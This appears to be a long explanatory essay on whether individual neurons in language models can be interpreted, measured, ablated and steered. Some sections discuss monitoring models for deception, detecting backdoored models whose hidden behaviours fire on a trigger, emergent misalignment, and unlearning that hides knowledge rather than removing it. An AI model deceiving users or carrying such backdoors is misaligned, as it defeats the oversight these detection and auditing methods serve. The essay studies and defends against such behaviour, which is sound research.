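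In all four families of dense models, which have a single MLP in each layer, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number they needed still rose.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
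| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Every one of these Gemma shares is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because they also kept the shared expert without counting it. When inneratom-ai included it, the share for the same model came to about 18%, which is what we would get if the shared expert had about 500 neurons in each layer and all of them were kept. Ranking all the active neurons together, so that the shared expert could lose its weakest ones too, brought the share down to 12%, which is still sparse but noticeably less so than 7.8%.

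The rise from 14,000 to 286,000 neurons is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret everything a large model does. Even if 90% of those neurons had one clear function, about 28,600 without one would still contribute to every token the largest Gemma model predicts. But these counts probably overstate how many neurons the models need. Both groups kept the neurons with the strongest activations, and a strongly activated neuron isn't always important. A method that chose neurons by their effect, as RelP does, might need fewer.

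The percentage limit also makes the larger models look somewhat worse. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount: 0.087 if the loss is 3, but 0.058 if the loss is 2. A larger model's predictions can therefore change less, and keeping them that close takes more neurons. This could explain some of the 20-fold increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The title of inneratom-ai's post claims more than its results show. Cammarata's claim that networks are "already clean" is mainly about whether neurons have understandable jobs, but the post measures how many neurons are in use. A network that uses 286,000 neurons isn't necessarily harder to understand, neuron by neuron, than one that uses 14,000. The group says it plans to test the 90% figure directly with a labelling study.

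### Does the router do some of the sorting?

inneratom-ai also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on only a few different tokens. But these neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them.

Suppose a neuron would respond to any word after a comma, but the router sends the expert that contains it almost only city names. Someone studying the neuron in the working model would see it respond to cities after commas and might call it a city neuron, even though the router had selected the cities.

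To check for this, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard method of grouping similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so in those models much of the apparent selectivity comes from grouping similar tokens. The group hasn't yet run this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. That model's choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result could differ.

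Even if it turns out the same way, the labels would still have some use. In normal operation the neuron only receives its own expert's tokens, so "city after a comma" would correctly predict when it is active. The label would describe the router and the neuron together, and we couldn't expect a similar neuron in a dense model to be as clean. This objection doesn't affect Cammarata's main figure or the circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B are dense models.

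The choice of texts used to get these results raises a more general concern. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want to interpret models partly to anticipate bad behaviour in new situations, where descriptions that work on ordinary web pages may not help. The post suggests testing descriptions on nonsense text, prompts designed to get round safety training, the strange tokens that make some models malfunction, and made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell us more than we would learn from reading the prompt.

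Neuron 8079 arguably meets that standard on the state-capital questions, because nothing in the prompt suggests that a small change could make the model answer "Texas". The 95% detection result doesn't clearly meet it, since a person could often predict that a neuron for Colorado will be active by noticing that the passage mentions Colorado.

The harshest comment reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* came from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The two percentages measure different things. Someone could know what nearly every employee in a large company does and still have very little idea how the company decides what to sell.

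### From 0 in 2023 to 90% in 2026

Cammarata contrasts his 90% with the results of 2023, when the median neuron in the one-layer model scored 0 out of 14. He also mentions the OpenAI project he started, later published by Bills and colleagues, in which about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons counted as interpretable even by the most generous measure. The studies behind the 0 and the 90% differ in almost every respect, so these figures don't by themselves show a rise from nearly nothing to nearly everything.

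| | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | one layer, with 512 neurons | Qwen3-32B, a full-sized modern model |
| Activations | 11 levels, from barely active to the maximum | mainly strong ones |
| Signs | one pole per neuron | two poles per neuron, counted separately |
| Inputs or outputs | an interpretation had to fit both | either the earlier text or the next word can connect the cases |
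| Tools | one person reading examples | automated tools, with a closer look at some neurons |
| What counts as success | a high score for confidence, specificity and fit | one main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Result | median score of 0 out of 14 | about 90% of poles |

An imaginary neuron shows how much the range of activations matters. Suppose it responds only to the *Titanic* at its two highest activation levels, to ships and voyages in general at the next three, and to nothing anyone can identify at the six lowest. A person who scored all 11 levels separately would give six of them a 0, so the median would be 0. Cammarata's method would give an equally correct result, that the neuron has one main function and a related secondary one.

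Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison with transcoder features suggests that real neurons behave somewhat like this. But a generous choice of range can't be the whole explanation. The same person, using the same rules, gave features in the one-layer model a median score of 12, so it was possible to pass the test.

The difference in results probably comes largely from the models. The one-layer model had only 512 neurons to represent Korean, DNA, citations, web addresses and all the other text found on the internet. Its average neuron was active on nearly half of all tokens, too often for a narrow description to fit. Qwen3-32B has far more neurons and many layers in which to combine them, so the one-layer results aren't evidence about it, and good results for Qwen don't show that Bricken and colleagues misjudged the model they had.

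Counting poles separately also helps, though it is hard to say how much. If the two poles of a neuron were independent and each had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would have a main job in about 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would have a different job at each pole.

The studies of 2026 also differ in what they count. Tigges and colleagues come closest to measuring a single causal role, Shone and Dunlap ask whether a neuron's output has one meaning, and Cammarata asks whether a person would recognise one main job. Their results point in the same direction, which is encouraging, but 90% on one criterion doesn't imply 90% on another. None of them requires that the neuron be impossible to split further, another criterion that *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists. The *Titanic* neuron might well fail that test, since someone could separate the ship from the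 steam engines.

Whether researchers gave up on neurons too soon depends on whether the methods or the models improved after 2023. In circuit tracing, it was clearly the methods. Tracing the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave poor results when researchers measured the MLP's outputs and good results when they measured its neurons. Arora and colleagues also complain that an important earlier study of learned features never ran its own tracing method on neurons, and tested them only by keeping those with the strongest activations. Omitting this simple comparison made features look more necessary than they were.

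The models may have improved too. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons let a model represent more concepts without using more neurons at once, and that mixture-of-experts designs enforce sparsity directly. If that is right, researchers in 2023 had good reason to give up on the neurons they were studying, but were wrong to assume that later models would be the same. Running 2026 tools on GPT-2 and the one-layer model would help settle this. If most of their neurons turn out to have one main function, the old methods were at fault.

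In practice, whether neurons in current models are good enough to use matters more than who was right in 2023. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden.

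## Does a neuron's activity predict or control the behaviour?

Most of the tests described so far measure how well a neuron's activity can be predicted from text. Tigges and colleagues, for example, report 95% accuracy at guessing from a passage whether a neuron is active. Monitoring a model requires predicting in the other direction, from the neuron's activity to what the model does. To change the model, we also need causal evidence, because a neuron can be a good sign of a behaviour without helping to cause it.

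### Neurons as detectors

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could detect harmful text without new training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its machine-written description, and the words that the J-lens produces from its output vector. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

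Trained classifiers usually did better, which isn't surprising because a classifier that reads a whole layer can copy any one of its neurons by giving weight to that neuron alone. With enough good examples, it should do at least as well as the neuron. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples yet. Someone has to describe the neurons first, but anyone can reuse descriptions such as those by Choi and colleagues for any number of searches.

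Detecting harmful text is also easier than predicting harmful behaviour. A neuron that responds to poisoning will be active both when the model summarises a detective novel about a poisoning and when it refuses to help a poisoner. Its activity would correctly indicate the subject of the text in both cases, but would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. To test whether a neuron predicts behaviour, researchers need examples in which the subject stays the same and the behaviour differs. Gao and colleagues came closer to this with H-Neurons, because they compared true and false answers to the same kind of quiz question.

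### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose a neuron is active in 90% of transcripts in which a model deceives the user and in 1% of honest ones. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, we should expect these results from 100,000 transcripts:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

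Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general, if s is the neuron's sensitivity, f is the proportion of honest transcripts that set it off and p is the proportion of transcripts that are deceptive, then

share of alarms that are right = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase this share only to 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 47%. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem because it compares one deceptive transcript with one honest transcript, regardless of how rare deception is. This neuron's AUROC would be about 0.945, which looks excellent.

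Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a transcript is flagged. A person who read the 1,089 flagged transcripts, about 1% of the total, would find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. But a system that automatically ended every flagged conversation would interrupt 999 honest ones to stop those 90.

Requiring two neurons to be active before raising an alarm could help a lot if their errors were independent. If both also had the same error rates, about 89% of these joint alarms would be correct. But errors are seldom independent. For example, two neurons that respond to talk of lying will both be active on a story about a con man. If the second neuron were active in half of the honest transcripts that set off the first, only about 14% of joint alarms would be correct.

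Researchers also need many honest transcripts to measure a low false-alarm rate. One false alarm in 100 honest transcripts gives an estimated rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If one in 1,000 transcripts is deceptive, the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from about 2% to 78%.

### What ablation can establish

An ablation experiment on a behaviour such as flattery has five steps:

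1. Choose a set of prompts and a way to score the behaviour, such as the percentage of replies that praise bad work.
2. Run the model normally and record the score.
3. Run it again with the neuron's activation replaced by another value on every token.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.
5. Repeat the experiment with random neurons from the same layer, and check how the model does on unrelated tasks.

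Mueller and colleagues list three common sources for the replacement value: zero, an average over many inputs, and the neuron's activation on a matched prompt with a different answer. The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 before plural verbs and 1 before singular ones, with an average of 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of "are". On a plural sentence, the three choices give very different effects:

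| Replacement | New activation | Measured effect | What the experiment removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.5 | the neuron's whole contribution |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | what distinguishes this sentence from a typical one |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 1.0 | what distinguishes plural from singular |

If the score falls, the behaviour depended on the neuron having its normal value on these prompts. The researcher still needs the fifth step to show that the effect is specific. A model that can no longer write grammatically will also flatter people less, but that would not show that its grammar neurons cause flattery.

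### What steering can establish

In a steering experiment, the researcher either sets the neuron's activation to a chosen value or adds its output vector to the residual stream. The scoring and controls are the same as for ablation. A change in behaviour shows only that adding this direction at this strength is enough to cause the change.

The strength of a push can be judged against the neuron's own activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Forcing a neuron to its 99th percentile therefore tests something it does on its own in some texts. The *Neuron Persona Library* used much stronger pushes, choosing for each neuron the strongest of four that still gave a coherent reply.

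Pushing a neuron strongly makes the model unstable. About a third of the replies changed when only the other prompts in the same batch were different. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 appeared again in reruns with three different batch layouts. But the experiment used only one question, so a neuron that makes the model call itself a virus when asked who it is may not have a similar effect in other conversations.

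Neuron 8079, which helps Llama identify a state's capital, is a better example of control. Arora and colleagues changed the model's answers without pushing the neuron's activity to an extreme, and the answers changed in a specific way that fitted the neuron's description.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors, which need no further training, steer models about as well as trained methods do. That may not be a high standard, since some trained methods did far worse than simple prompting in *AxBench*. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", but adding the vector everywhere ignores that context.

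### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The longest argument about prediction and control concerns facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" and argued that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on a handful of MLP neurons, mostly in the top layers. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, which estimates how much the probability of the correct answer rises as the neuron's activation goes from zero to its natural value. They used several paraphrased prompts for each fact and kept the neurons that scored high on most of them, an average of 4.13 per fact. Suppressing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%.

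The suppression result is weaker evidence than it may seem. If only one neuron changes, its score is exactly the drop in probability when its activation goes from its natural value to zero. The search therefore selects neurons whose suppression lowers the probability, which is what the experiment then finds. Better evidence is that the same neurons matter across different wordings and that suppressing them has little effect on other answers.

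A 29% fall in the correct answer's probability also often leaves the model's answer unchanged. If "Ottawa" had a probability of 60%, it would still have about 43%, which is probably more than any other city. The neurons may also not be specific to one fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. So more than a quarter of the neurons identified for the Ottawa fact may relate to capitals in general.

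### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If a model stores a fact in a particular place, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They studied whole layers instead of single neurons. To find a fact, they used causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
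2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy version again, but restore the original MLP outputs for one token in a few neighbouring layers.
4. See how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues used ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, to change a fact. ROME changes the output vectors of the neurons in one layer by adding a different multiple of the same vector to each. Hase and colleagues measured the edit's success as the increase in the probability of the new, false answer, divided by the largest possible increase.

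The test covered 652 facts at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful when tracing had found more of the fact in that layer, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME may work too well to be a good test on its own. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

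Their explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. Causal tracing can correctly identify where a fact usually enters the stream even if that isn't the best place to change it. Likewise, a successful edit to Dai and colleagues' neurons doesn't show that the fact was stored in them beforehand, because the same edit might have worked on other neurons too.

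### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether the neurons contain knowledge. They ran the same search on grammar, using BERT, a model that can fill in missing words. In "Carl cures those horses", the model should prefer "those" to "that". They found two neurons. One appeared in all the results for "these" and "those", and the other appeared in 93% of the results for "this" and 75% of the results for "that".

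This version of the search adjusts its threshold until it has between two and five neurons, so the small number is partly a product of the method. But the search also found the same neuron for nearly every noun, which the method didn't guarantee. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of words that had played no part in the search, such as "both", "several" and "various", and raised the probability of most singular ones. This is good evidence that the neuron has a systematic effect.

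However, suppression seldom changed which word the model preferred. In the most affected of four grammar tests, accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%. Facts were also hard to change by editing knowledge neurons. In tests by Yao and colleagues, cited by Niu and colleagues, these edits produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts.

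Niu and colleagues also found that suppressing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" isn't grammatically plural, since it can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural nouns. They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of which words go together, not grammar or facts. The example doesn't quite establish this. Scattered things are usually numerous, so suppressing a neuron that represented "more than one" would have the same effect as suppressing one that tracked which words occur together.

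Their tests of ROME are more convincing. After an edit that made GPT-2 recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit made it follow "the authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are", it still used "are" for pilots. These edits changed the model's response to particular words and left the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

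Niu and colleagues also require symmetry. If an edit makes the model give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The edited model still answered "Italy". This is a fair test of whether an edit is useful, but a less fair test of whether the neurons hold knowledge, because a model may learn the two directions of a fact separately from different sentences. In that case, editing one direction should not change the other.

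Later research has mostly tried to improve the editing. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) changes groups of related neurons across several layers, and reports more accurate and stable edits than the usual methods, with less computation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) ranks neurons by their contribution to each token of the answer and edits the highest-ranked ones. Hase and colleagues' results show why better edits can't establish where a model stores its facts.

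The work on Llama suggests a position between the two sides. Shone and Dunlap found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, which fits Niu and colleagues' view that no small group contains it. But most of those neurons represent related concepts, and neuron 8079 has much the same role for many cities. That is hard to explain as a simple association between words. A fact such as Austin being the capital of Texas seems to come from several reusable parts, so removing one part can damage many facts while barely affecting any particular one.

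### When other parts of the model compensate

Another possible reason for the weak effects of suppression is that units in later layers can change their activity after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair or the Hydra effect. It differs from ordinary redundancy, in which several neurons were already doing the same job before the ablation.

Suppose the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 4, and one neuron contributes 3 of this. Removing the neuron would reduce the difference to 1 if nothing else changed. But a neuron in a later layer, which is nearly inactive when the plural signal is strong, becomes active and adds 2. The difference falls only to 3, so the experimenter measures an effect of 1 for a neuron that contributed 3.

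Some compensation can happen even if no other neuron changes its activity. If an ablation makes the residual stream vector 10% shorter, the rescaling before the logits are computed makes what remains about 11% larger.

Researchers can measure the neuron's direct contribution by holding all later units at their values from the normal run. In the example, this would give the full effect of 3. But it would exclude any influence the neuron normally has through later neurons, so it is best to report both figures. Researchers can also search for the backups. The search method in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) ablates the neurons it has found, then searches again for others that self-repair had hidden.

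### The most specific neurons may not matter most

The neurons with the clearest labels do not necessarily contribute most to a behaviour. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (Yang et al.) tested whether they do for toxic language. Direct preference optimization (DPO) finetunes a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and can make it much less toxic. According to the paper, weakening the neurons that promote toxic words is not enough to explain this reduction.

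Those neurons accounted for only 4.9% of the reduction, measured along a direction that a classifier had learned to associate with toxicity. The rest came from small changes spread over four groups of neurons, two that removed toxicity and two that promoted its opposite. The output vectors of many of these neurons point very slightly along the toxic direction or against it, even though the neurons don't promote toxic words.

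Small changes can add up, as an invented example shows. Suppose DPO lowers the activation of one toxic neuron by 1, and the neuron's output vector has a component of 1 along the toxic direction. DPO also lowers the activations of 2,000 other neurons by 1, but their output vectors each have a component of only 0.01 along that direction. The toxic neuron contributes 1 to the total reduction and the others together contribute 20, so the only neuron that anyone would label "toxic" accounts for less than 5% of it.

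The 4.9% depends on how well the classifier's direction represents toxicity. But Yang et al. also have causal evidence, because directly changing the activations of the four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did, without harming the model's general ability. The result explains what DPO changed, but it doesn't explain what makes the original model toxic. Ablating the toxic neurons might still reduce toxic language effectively, even though DPO mostly works by other means.

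### Information that the model doesn't use

A neuron can also carry information that has no effect on the behaviour being studied. When a model reads a dated letter, its activations may well contain some trace of the day of the week. A classifier could then learn to identify the day from them, even if the model would have written the same reply to a letter dated any other day.

Mueller and colleagues note that researchers often didn't use causal tests to check claims based on such classifiers. They add that a classifier may have learned to detect a different property that happens to accompany the intended one. For example, a "deception" classifier trained on stories might have learned to detect tense conversations.

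The activity of H-Neurons predicts false answers moderately well, but switching them off doesn't make answers more accurate. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported a similar failure with directions instead of neurons. They studied 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Anthropic had previously used the answers to a few simple questions to find a direction that detects when such models are about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the same questions, but steering along it was no better at switching the backdoors off than steering along random directions.

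A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph, so checking for side effects only with multiple-choice questions could make steering look safer than it is.

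### Finding hidden behaviours in finetuned models

Neurons may be more useful for finding what finetuning has changed. A finetuned model begins as a copy of another model, so each neuron has an exact counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap compared these pairs in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, some had emergent misalignment, and others had been through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it.

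Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so an auditor who knows what a neuron did in the original model can reasonably guess what a change to that neuron will do. The neurons helped auditors find the hidden behaviours, including when they used methods that work from the models' weights.

Working from the weights has an advantage over comparing activations because it doesn't require prompts that bring out the difference between the models. OpenAI's search for the toxic persona feature relied on such prompts, since it began with the features whose activations differed most between the two models (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*). If a backdoor responds only to one unusual phrase and the test prompts don't contain it, the two models' activations may be almost identical, but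 their weights will still differ.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Yang et al. similarly describe DPO as masking toxic abilities that the model still has.

This kind of audit requires the original model as well as the finetuned one, but companies often publish only the final version. It is also much easier when a short round of finetuning has added a single behaviour than when a model has gone through many rounds for different purposes. If a model learned to flatter people from its original training text, there is no earlier version without that tendency to use for comparison. An auditor would then have to pick out the relevant neurons from hundreds of thousands by their descriptions and effects, and test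 them by ablation and steering.

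## Why might a sound match still not amount to a theory?

Suppose an auditor's candidate neuron passes every test. It is active when, and only when, the model flatters someone, its output promotes words of praise, ablating it makes the model honest, and forcing its activation up brings the flattery back. The auditor then knows where to intervene, but may still not know why the model flatters people, how it selects whom to flatter, or what it will do in an untested kind of conversation.

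### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr described this gap in *Vision* (1982). He thought that we need to answer three questions to understand any machine that processes information, and he used a cash register as one example.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model naming a state's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why? | a sum, because the bill shouldn't depend on the order of the goods | the name most likely to come next, because training rewarded good predictions |
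| Algorithmic | By what procedure? | add the digits from the right and carry | perhaps find the state, then its capital |
| Implementation | In what hardware? | wheels or a chip | multiplications on a chip |

Marr made this point about the grandmother cell. If a physiologist found one, we would know that it existed, but not how the brain builds it from the outputs of other cells, or why the brain would need one.

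Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same levels to neural networks. They point out that we know essentially everything at the implementation level, since anyone with the weights can compute every activation exactly. We lack that knowledge at the other two levels. A neuron's label provides part of the algorithmic level, because it states what an activation represents, but it doesn't give the steps that turn one representation into the next.

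The case against treating matches as a theory can be set out like this:

1. A theory of how a model does something has to state what it computes and why, and by what procedure, well enough to predict new cases.
2. From a sound match we learn only when a unit is active and what changes when someone removes it or forces it up.
3. Collecting more matches of the same kind doesn't supply the procedure.
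4. The tests that support a match, or a circuit of matched units, can support several incompatible procedures equally well.
5. Those tests cover only the texts that researchers sampled.

If all five are true, even a large collection of sound matches may fall short of a theory.

Whether we need a theory depends on what we want. Aspirin relieved headaches for more than seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. He found that it stops the body making substances called prostaglandins. This mechanism also explains the damage aspirin does to the stomach, which no record of cured headaches would have predicted. People who want to predict what a model will do in new situations are asking for something closer to Vane's result.

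The description of what a match provides is mostly fair, though the best matches provide a little more. Turning down neuron 8079 changed Llama's answer from "Austin" to "Texas", which is evidence about the order of the model's steps as well as about the neuron. This result doesn't show how the model gets from Texas to Austin. The other three premises need more evidence.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

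It is hard to check whether matches add up to a procedure in a system that nobody understands. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that people understand completely, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its "behaviours".

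They first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that mattered to only one or two games. Some stopped only *Donkey Kong*, so a neuroscientist might call them Donkey Kong transistors.

Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two binary digits. Suppose, for example, that a transistor handles the carry when a sum goes above 255, and *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that produces such a sum while starting up. The ablation result would be correct, repeatable and specific to one game, but the label would still be wrong about what the transistor does.

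Observing the transistors gave no better results. The activity of some closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they plotted had no direct connection with brightness. The match probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

They also looked for patterns across all the transistors at once, which is closer to what researchers do with learned features. They described the chip's activity during *Space Invaders* as a mixture of six underlying signals and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Some of the matches were real. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. But a person who knew all this would still be a long way from the textbook explanation, which describes what the chip does without mentioning transistors: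 it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out, stores the result and fetches the next one.

This is good evidence that true matches don't automatically reveal the procedure behind the behaviour. Language models may not be as bad a case, though. A processor runs whatever program the game cartridge supplies, so we shouldn't expect to find *Donkey Kong* in the chip. But whatever a language model has learned about Texas is in its own weights, and some of its neurons could well be specialised for it.

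The experiments were also cruder than they had to be. Starting a game involves many operations, so it is hard to tell what any one transistor contributes. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors could have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat one mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can similarly narrow what they test by using matched prompts, such as those that differ only in whether a subject is singular or plural.

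### Adding on a clock

Researchers did find the procedure in one small neural network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. In the same way, a clock adds modulo 12, so 8 hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

The network's neurons look odd when examined individually. A neuron might be strongly active when one of the inputs is 3, 11, 19, 27 and so on, about every eight numbers. Someone could describe this pattern accurately without knowing what it was for.

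It makes sense once we think of the numbers as positions on a circle. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The only angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

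The first identity requires the product cos x cos y. A hypothetical neuron could output this product when it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons in the real network only approximate such products, several at a time. The table shows the values the hypothetical neuron would work with, counting 12 o'clock as 0.

| Numbers to add | Answer | cos x cos y | sin x sin y | cos(x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
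| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 9 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The neuron is most active when both numbers are 0 or both are 6. The label "both numbers near 0, or both near 6" would be excellent and would pass a test of specificity or sensitivity, but it would make the neuron seem polysemantic, because the two cases have no obvious connection. The identity explains why they belong together and why the network needs other neurons for 3 and 9.

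The network gives each candidate answer c a logit roughly proportional to cos(x + y − c). The right answer gets the highest logit, but on one circle the neighbouring answers score nearly as well. The network separates them more clearly by adding up the scores from several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. The following table uses two circles, with steps of 30 and 150 degrees.

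| Distance from the right answer | Score on the first circle | Score on the second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With both circles, the best wrong answer scores half as much as the right one. The table also predicts the mistakes that a slightly noisy network would make. Its most common wrong answers should be two hours out with both circles working, one hour out if someone removed the second circle, and five hours out if someone removed the first. Nobody could work this out from the neurons' labels. Nanda and colleagues ran a similar check on the real network. Removing the handful of wave frequencies it relies on ruined its answers, while removing all the other frequencies did no harm.

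So a complete list of accurate labels can leave out the procedure, although the oddly regular neurons were among the clues that led researchers to it. Addition is also a favourable case, because the researchers knew exactly what the network was computing and that computation has a short mathematical description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on unreliable rules of thumb. For behaviour like that, there may be no mathematical identity to find, and a long list of what each unit contributes might be the whole explanation.

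### Several explanations for one network

Even when researchers look for a procedure, more than one may pass their tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

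There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler logical steps, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". These two always give the same output but have different intermediate steps, so we would expect the network to be using one or the other.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then listed every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

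Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. The test for this is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one pair of inputs, say 0 and 0.
2. Take the neurons that supposedly represent "x or y", and replace their activations with those from another run, say on 1 and 0.
3. Work out what the algorithm would give if "x or y" were true and "x and y" were still false. The answer is 1.
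4. Check whether the network's output is now 1 as well.

A mapping between an algorithm and neurons is perfect if the two agree for every such swap. There were 159 perfect mappings, not counting any that could be extended, and both algorithms had some. This test is much stricter than ablation, but it didn't settle which algorithm the network uses.

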